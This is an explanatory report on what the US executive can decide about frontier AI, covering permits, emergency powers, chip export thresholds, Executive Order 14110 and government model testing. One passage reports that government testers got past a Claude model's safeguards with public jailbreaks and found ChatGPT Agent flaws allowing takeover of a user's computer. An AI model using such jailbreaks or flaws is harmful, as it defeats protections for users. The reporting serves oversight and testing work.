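# What a national executive can decide about frontier AI: chips, permits, power, purchasing and safety

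## What a national executive can decide, and what limits it

A national executive is the head of state or government and the ministries and agencies that answer to them. It does not include legislatures or courts. Since 2022, several executives have made decisions aimed at frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and at the compute used to train and run them. Compute means either the computing work itself, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), or the chips that do it. The US executive matters most here because most frontier developers and chip designers are subject to US law.

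Even so, a frontier developer gets most of what it needs from someone other than the president. Suppose a company wants to build a one-gigawatt data centre in the United States, drawing roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and train a frontier model in it. The company would need the following.

| What the project needs | Who decides | What the president can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | Local government, sometimes voters directly | Offer federal land; almost nothing on private land |
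| Air and water permits | Mostly state agencies, under federal and state statutes | Set federal standards; speed up environmental review where a federal agency acts, funds or permits |
| Electricity and a grid connection | Utilities, grid operators and state commissions; for interstate transmission the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent regulator | Nominate FERC's members and, after a ruling of June 2026, probably dismiss them |
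| AI chips | Chip companies, which choose whom to supply | Little at home; license chips that leave the country |
| Imported steel and equipment | Suppliers; Congress, which holds the tariff power and has delegated parts of it | Set tariffs under trade statutes, within their limits |
| Money | The company, its lenders and shareholders | Review, and sometimes block, foreign stakes |
| Foreign engineers | The company | Grant or refuse visas under rules Congress sets |
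| Training data | The company; courts, in copyright suits | Little |
| Starting the training run | The company, subject to state AI statutes | No general licence to grant or refuse |
| Releasing the model | The company, subject to state AI statutes | Ask for tests, and bargain |
| Private customers at home | The customers | Little |
| Customers abroad | The customers and their governments | Restrict some dealings through export rules or emergency powers |
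| Government customers | Agencies, with money Congress appropriates | Choose suppliers and contract terms |

Only export licences and federal purchasing are mainly under the executive's control. Local consent to data centres is largely outside its control and has become harder to get. In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A president cannot simply cancel such measures by executive order. Similarly, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Congress can pre-empt state AI laws by passing a federal statute that overrides them, but a president generally cannot do so alone.

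Training itself needs no general federal permission. Lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), said the United States has many state AI statutes but no comprehensive federal one.

### Where executive power comes from

Most executive power over AI is delegated authority, which a legislature grants by statute, within whatever limits the statute sets. Export control is the clearest example. On 26 August 2022, the Commerce Department's export-control office sent the chip designer Nvidia a letter requiring a licence, effective immediately, to export certain chips to China and Russia, as Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues recount in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024).

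Emergency powers also come from statutes, but the president can use them only after declaring an emergency. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which covers dealings with foreign parties. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 used it to tell the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. That instruction relied on an emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

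A president also picks the people who run agencies and tells many of them what to pursue. The president nominates FERC's commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and their rules can affect how a gigawatt data centre connects to the grid.

As a large customer, the executive has leverage over the AI companies it buys from. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. That language conflicted with the usage restrictions in the contract with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

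The executive's remaining tool is persuasion, which can be friendly or coercive. Coercion can work because the executive has powers that it may never have to use or defend in court. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry, unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the law was uncertain and that this helped Hegseth, who only needed a threat credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

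### What an executive order does

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) notes that nobody seriously disputes the power. An order has the force of law only if its authority comes from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's own powers, or from an act of Congress.

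The process for preparing an executive order is mostly custom. Agencies comment on a draft, the White House budget office coordinates their comments, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel checks the result for legality. President Kennedy set out this procedure in a 1962 executive order, but a president can ignore it without legal consequence.

An executive order cannot create a new power over private firms. Biden's 2023 order led the Commerce Department to demand reports from developers on training runs and safety tests. It could do so because the Defense Production Act already let it collect information from industry. Without that statute, the department could only have requested the reports. Companies that object to an order usually sue the agency carrying it out, since the Supreme Court has held that the main statute on agency procedure does not apply directly to the president.

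Orders are also easy to undo. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each reversed a predecessor's order on the same policy, in 1993, 2001 and 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Congress can make an order last by writing it into statute or by passing later laws that build on it. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified President Harding's 1923 order creating a petroleum reserve in Alaska when it passed the Alaska Statehood Act, whether or not Harding had full authority to issue the order at the time.

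### An order to halt a training run

The leading case on presidents who act without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the order. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that authority for the seizure had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither supplied it.

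Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress. A president who acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation has the most power, because he has his own powers plus all those Congress can delegate, and judges will presume that he acted lawfully. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on theory. A president who acts against Congress's express or implied will has the least power, because he has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress holds over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had set up procedures for seizing plants, which Truman had not used, and in 1947 had considered and rejected seizure as a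 way to settle labour disputes.

If the president ordered the company with the one-gigawatt data centre to stop training because officials believed the half-trained model was dangerous, government lawyers would first look for a statute to support the order. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues reviewed the candidate statutes to see whether existing law could support a full system of tracking and licensing for frontier AI, and their short answer was no. A single halt would require less legal authority than that, but the existing statutes are still a poor fit for it.

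The Defense Production Act allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In theory, the government could use this power to steer chips away from a developer that fails safety conditions, or use the Act's related power over contracts to make the developer put other work first. Bullock and colleagues call this unprecedentedly aggressive. No administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the pandemic the government used its power over contracts to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop an activity. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the Act's latest extension ran only through September of that year, so an order signed after that would depend on a renewal.

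The wording of Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to letting a president shut down AI systems. In a national emergency, it authorises the seizure or shutdown of electronic devices, a term that might cover servers. Bullock and colleagues rated its use for AI oversight unlikely. Presidents use IEEPA constantly, by contrast, but it requires a foreign threat and a foreign party. It might stop an American company from selling access to its model overseas, but it offers little power to stop one from training a model at home on chips it already owns.

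So the order would probably fall in the zone of twilight, though the company's lawyers would try to place it in the category where presidential power is weakest. They could argue that Congress has already set out in statutes how a president may direct industry in an emergency, and that the order bypasses those statutes, as Truman's did.

Congress may yet settle the matter through the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The bill has no legal effect while it is pending. If Congress voted it down, the president would be in a worse position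 than if there had been no bill, because a challenger could cite the vote as the steel companies cited the votes of 1947.

Even if the bill passed, it might not cover this halt. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that a company offers to others. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and a model still in training has earned nothing. If a president stopped the run anyway, Congress would already have legislated on shutdowns without covering his case, which would make his legal position under Jackson's scheme weak, though not hopeless.

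Whether Congress should grant the power is a separate dispute. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a government able to shut down a dangerous model could also shut down one whose owner or output it dislikes. Cato wants a clear threshold for executive action and a hearing before a judge. It cites a draft from Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Cato concedes that strict protections would slow the response to a real incident.

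The company might stop training even if it expected to win in court. According to Rozenshtein, a firm that received a Defense Production Act order would comply under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days.

### Two Supreme Court rulings of 2026

An unlawful measure can last more than a year before the courts end it. President Trump first invoked IEEPA to announce tariffs on 1 February 2025. Lower courts ruled against him but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026.

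The Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA gives the president no power to impose tariffs. The Act lets him "regulate" imports, and the government argued that a tariff is milder than an outright ban, which the Act plainly permits. Chief Justice Roberts answered that taxing differs in kind from the other powers in the Act, and that when Congress delegates the power to tax, it does so expressly. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), an analysis for members of Congress, stresses that little of the reasoning beyond this had majority support. Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an executive claiming a power of vast economic or political significance must show clear authorisation from Congress. Three more reached the same result by ordinary reading of the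 text. Rozenshtein, writing five days after the ruling, credited the doctrine with bringing down the tariffs, but only Roberts and the two justices who joined him in full relied on it.

After the ruling, the president can still use IEEPA to block or prohibit foreign transactions, which is the power that matters for chips and cloud services. He can also still tax imported steel and aluminium for a data centre under section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which explicitly refers to duties. The ruling does more to limit improvised uses of old statutes. Anyone who argues that a 1934 provision about devices allows the president to halt AI training now has to explain why Congress did not say so more plainly.

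*Trump v. Slaughter*, by contrast, expanded the president's power. Congress had allowed the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and the Court had upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that agencies exercise executive power if they write binding rules, decide cases and sue in the government's name, so the president must be able to remove the people who run them.

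The holding covers only the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can order studies of an industry, including AI developers. But dozens of commissions have similar removal protections, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) names FERC among those whose protections now look precarious. The Federal Reserve is the exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*.

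A president who can dismiss a commissioner still cannot rewrite the statute that the commission applies, and he needs the Senate to confirm a permanent replacement. Congress could limit him further, for example by barring a commission from acting without a minimum number of members. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill reducing these agencies' powers. Democrats won majorities in Congress in the November 2026 midterms, but any new limit that Trump, a Republican, opposes will need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

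### Parliamentary and one-party executives

Jackson's question comes up less often in a parliamentary system where the government has a secure majority. If ministers lack a power over AI, they can usually get it from parliament, and the same majority can pass the budget for it. Their limits are legislative time, rebellious members of their own side, the courts in countries where a constitution binds parliament, and the next election. In a one-party state the ruling party controls the legislature and the courts, so a legal challenge to a halted training run would be unlikely to succeed. The limits there are more practical, such as whether local officials carry out the central government's decisions and whether it gets accurate information about what its companies are doing. The limit in the table's row for chips applies to both kinds of government. If the chips come from abroad, another country's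 executive may decide whether they arrive.

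## Controls on AI chip exports, October 2022 to January 2025

Chips were the first part of frontier AI that the US executive tried to control, partly because few companies designed and made them. In 2022 Nvidia designed most of the chips that developers used to train large models, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured them. Chips are also physical goods, so officials can count them and ask where they went, which is harder to do with algorithms because they can be emailed abroad.

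The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) already gave the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security the power to require licences for exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Unlike the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, ECRA does not require the president to declare an emergency first. The bureau can also impose a control immediately and take comments afterwards, as it did on 7 October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. When companies complained about the speed, the bureau answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. But the act also requires the bureau to consider the effect on the US economy before imposing a control, and to keep checking whether its controls are damaging American technological leadership.

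From 21 October, the 2022 rule restricted exports of AI chips to China. It also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips, and the help that Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China. Without these additional restrictions, China could have bought the equipment to make the chips it could no longer import.

### How a licence application works

Suppose Nvidia had wanted to sell 1,000 H100s, its best AI chip at the time, to a Chinese cloud company in early 2023. It would first have classified the chip. The Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item a number, and AI chips above certain performance thresholds are 3A090. An exporter can usually classify its own product or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to do it. Although TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, the chip falls under US jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule, which covers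 some goods made abroad with American technology or software.

Nvidia would then have checked the destination and the buyer. Any 3A090 chip going to China needed a licence. Further restrictions could apply if the buyer was on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the US government considers a security or foreign-policy concern.

Applicants use an online system to describe the goods, the buyer and the intended use. The bureau shares the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under a 1995 executive order, they have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case can move up through a series of committees and eventually reach the president. The order allows 90 days in total, not counting some delays, such as time spent waiting for information from the applicant.

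Officials applied a presumption of denial to most chip sales to China, refusing them unless the applicant persuaded them to make an exception. For some factories in China whose owners had headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries, the bureau instead reviewed chipmaking items case by case, considering the level of technology, the factory's customers and its plans for complying with the rules. Because a presumption of denial is a policy on using discretion, an administration can allow more sales by changing it without changing the technical thresholds.

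Officials can approve an application, return it without a decision or tell the applicant that they intend to deny it. They can attach conditions to an approval, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report where the chips are. Outsiders usually cannot see the outcome or any conditions, because ECRA requires the bureau to keep licensing information confidential unless it finds that releasing it is in the national interest.

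After a sale, US officials may try to inspect the site where the chips are supposed to be. A wilful violation of the controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. It is also illegal to knowingly resell, move or service an item that someone else exported without the required licence. These penalties can be enforced only if investigators can trace a chip through any distributors and shell companies that handled it.

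### The October 2022 thresholds

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds together. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its processing speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations had to reach 4,800. The bureau later named the second measure total processing performance (TPP) and gave it a clearer formula:

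**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the computation in AI models consists largely of them. The formula includes a 2 because chip companies count each one as two operations in their data sheets. Multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length therefore gives the same result.

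The formula includes bit length because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits gets the same score, 4,800, as one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest counts. Some chips can also run faster by skipping zeros in the data, and companies often advertise that higher speed, but the formula uses the speed without skipping.

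Using Nvidia's published speeds at 16 bits, the results under the 2022 rule were:

| Chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip speed | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | about 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Yes |

The A100 was slightly above one threshold and exactly at the other, so the bureau presumably chose the numbers with that chip in mind. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 for China. It calculates as fast as the A100 but has a slower connection to other chips, and this alone avoided the licence requirement. Nvidia later slowed the H100's connection in the same way and sold that version as the H800.

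The controls included connection speed because training a large model takes thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging intermediate results, and a chip that is waiting for data does no useful work. The A800 could still be used for training after its connection speed was cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Engineers can partly compensate for the slower connection by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

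### The October 2023 rule

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips outside the controls could train AI models almost as well as controlled chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, dropped the connection-speed threshold. (In one reply to commenters, the bureau says the rule kept this threshold, but the control text does not contain it.) The A800 and H800 now needed licences because their total processing performance was above 4,800.

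Dropping that threshold created another possible loophole. If only TPP mattered, a company could divide a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and sell the customer more of them. The bureau therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area.

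The A100 can serve as an example. It has an area of about 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density. Each would be far below 4,800, but the 2023 rule would still catch it:

| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
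| Lighter | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Exporters could send data-centre chips under the lighter control to China without a normal licence if they notified the bureau first. Agencies then had 25 days to review the notice and could object. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

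Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell outside both levels. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon is large, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is only about 2.9. That exceeds 1.6, but the 1.6 threshold applied only to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400. At the H20's TPP, the density threshold was 3.2.

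The H20's TPP was less than a sixth of the H100's, but TPP measures only arithmetic speed. How fast a trained model generates text often depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. The H200, which the Trump administration later agreed to license for China, has the same TPP as the H100 but larger and faster memory.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The bureau cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. For most of the newly covered countries, the bureau applied a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Renting time on chips abroad was harder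 to restrict because the chips do not go to the customer, so the bureau asked cloud companies for advice.

### The arguments in 2022 and 2023

The Biden administration officially justified the controls on military grounds. In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The bureau thought that requiring licenses only for sales to China's armed forces would not be enough, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones.

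Critics replied that most Chinese weapons use older chips that China can make itself. The bureau conceded that this was true of some weapons, but not of the most advanced ones or the supercomputers that help design them. This answer is reasonable but supports a narrower policy than the one the bureau adopted. Most buyers of AI chips in China are commercial companies, and the case for restricting all of them depends heavily on how much one expects general AI capability to matter to military power.

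Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a broader reason in September 2022. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips.

Some people concerned with AI safety supported the controls because a lead could also give developers more time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that if American developers were well ahead of China, they could use some of the lead to understand how their models work before building the most powerful ones. The bureau did not give this as a reason for the 2022 rule. The argument also assumes that the leading companies would choose to slow down. The export controls don't require them to, and the companies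 compete with each other as well as with China.

Companies' most immediate objection was lost revenue. Nvidia told investors in August 2022 that the government's first licensing letter put about $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk. Unnamed industry commenters in the bureau's 2023 summary added that American firms often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, so losing it could eventually weaken the lead the controls were meant to protect. Others warned that acting without allies would hand the sales to foreign competitors.

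Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued that the controls would encourage China to build its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that Chinese suppliers might benefit, but said it had targeted items that China needed and did not make. Chinese leaders had wanted a self-sufficient chip industry well before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only cause of that effort, but they did give Chinese AI companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers. The disagreement is partly about timing. One commenter who doubted the controls expected China to manage without American chips eventually, but slowly and at high cost. That delay could matter a great deal to someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive. Someone who expects a contest lasting decades might prefer to keep China dependent on American chips.

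Both supporters and opponents of the controls worried about smuggling. An AI chip is small and valuable, and a buyer in a third country can resell it. In 2023 the bureau added new warning signs for exporters to look for, but they could still legally ship chips to many countries with weak controls of their own.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's last answer was to license AI chips worldwide. It published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The Framework sorted countries into three tiers, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarises:

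- Eighteen allies, including Britain, France and Japan, could keep buying chips largely freely.
- About 120 other countries faced caps.
- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries remained barred.

The bureau set the caps in TPP, so a country could buy fewer fast chips or more slow ones. The basic allocation for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes an exception for small orders, which let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using up its country's allocation.

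Large cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a status that let them build in middle-tier countries without individual licences. They could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one of those countries and 25 per cent in all of them together. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

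The Framework also contained the first US export control on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Without it, a government that could not buy enough chips to train a frontier model might have obtained a finished one instead.

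The theory behind the AI Diffusion Rule was that whoever hosts the largest data centres will have a say in how people use advanced AI. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's aims as keeping the inputs to advanced AI away from adversaries and keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Caps would also make smuggling harder to hide, because a small country could no longer import far more chips than it could plausibly use.

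The Framework's obvious drawback was the damage to relations with the middle-tier countries, which included India, Israel and Switzerland and which could respond by looking for another supplier. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, reported that Nvidia publicly opposed the Framework. The law firm Gibson Dunn still expected the Framework's aims to survive the change of president. Its *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), published ten days after Trump took office, advised companies to start preparing for the Framework.

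On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the Framework. The main requirements were due to start two days later, so companies never had to comply with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticizes the Framework for burdensome rules and for having "downgraded" dozens of countries to second-tier status.

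That announcement was a press release that told enforcement staff not to apply the Framework and promised a formal repeal later, but it did not repeal the regulation. The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Two months later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, still described the rescission as "planned" in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). After that decision, the law firm Pillsbury warned clients that the Framework was still legally in effect. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a company that relied on the press release was also relying on later officials to honour it.

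## The first American safety order and its repeal, 2023 to 2025

The chip controls put no duties on an American company training a model at home. The Biden administration began by seeking voluntary commitments from these companies, and on 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made them. The companies agreed to test the security of their models before release, share information about managing risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

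The commitments were weak as rules. They mostly covered models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time, and they set no minimum tests. Nobody outside the companies had a right to check compliance. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so it could perhaps have acted against a company that broke its word. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

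### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), fills 36 pages and covers safety, jobs, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Only a few paragraphs, which concern "dual-use foundation models", put duties on frontier developers. The order defined these models as broadly trained, with at least tens of billions of parameters, and able to seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

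The legal basis for the reports was section 705, the part of the Defense Production Act on collecting information from industry. A company that wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department already used this power to survey industries that supply the military. Biden gave the department 90 days to start using it on AI developers, who had to report:

- any current or planned training of these models, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
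- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to make them safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: easier access to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

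The order required companies to report test results but did not directly require them to run the tests, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. The Commerce Department also could not use section 705 to stop a training run if the results were alarming, because the section only authorizes collecting information.

### Where the thresholds fell

The order left the Commerce Department to decide which models and computing clusters were large enough to report. Until it did, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

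Engineers estimate the operations in a training run with a simple rule:

**Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so the calculation counts only the active parameters.

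Take a model with one trillion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵

That is just under the threshold, so its developer would not have had to report it. Trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens, the same model would have reached 10²⁶ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are lower still. The administration had therefore set the threshold for the next generation of models and exempted nearly every model on the market.

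The threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Such a cluster would reach the model threshold in:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

This assumes that every chip works at full speed throughout. At 40 per cent of full speed, which is closer to what large training runs achieve, it would take about 29 days.

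At 16 bits, a cluster needs about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. The cluster's maximum is 9.9 × 10¹⁹ at 16 bits, slightly below 10²⁰, but about twice as high at 8 bits. The order did not specify which bit length to use, whereas the chip controls had used whichever one gave the highest score.

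A training-compute threshold is useful because a company can calculate a model's compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms can make a model more capable with the same compute, and a company can train a small model to imitate a large one. The order also didn't specify whether to count further training after the main run.

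In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had started demanding reports. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to collect them every quarter but never finalized it. Section 705 keeps most answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any report changed what a developer did.

### The AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements

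Two days after Biden signed the order, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain, which was founding its own institute. The American institute was part of NIST and had no power to regulate. Congress did not pass a law to create it but set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024.

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release and work with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute and its British counterpart would work together to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were voluntary and did not let the institute delay a release.

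In one of its first tests, the institute attacked the safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. It used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked. In December it reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. Both companies released their models anyway. The tests gave officials direct evidence about frontier models, where previously they had relied largely on the companies.

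### What the repeal ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many other Biden orders. Three days later he signed a new order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one and to write an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

| Part of the 2023 policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | The president's instruction ended, and the rule for quarterly reports stayed unfinished |
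| Reports on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services | The instruction ended; the Commerce Department had proposed a rule in January 2024 but not finished it |
| NIST guidance already published | It stayed available and voluntary |
| US AI Safety Institute | It continued, under a new name from June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | They continued |
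| Voluntary commitments of 2023 | They had never depended on the order |
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The repeal did not change it, so a later president could use it again while the Act is in force |

The institute did lose people. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, around the time NIST was cutting recently hired staff.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But CAISI kept much of the institute's work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick put more emphasis on foreign models and on defending American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

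The cooperation with developers also continued. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI made further agreements with developers in 2026.

### Evaluation and standards in the AI Action Plan

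The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan made CAISI the lead agency for testing frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers, and recommended hiring leading AI researchers to do the work. NIST and CAISI were to publish guidance to help other agencies evaluate AI systems. The plan also called for research into the science of evaluation and for agencies to meet at least twice a year to compare methods.

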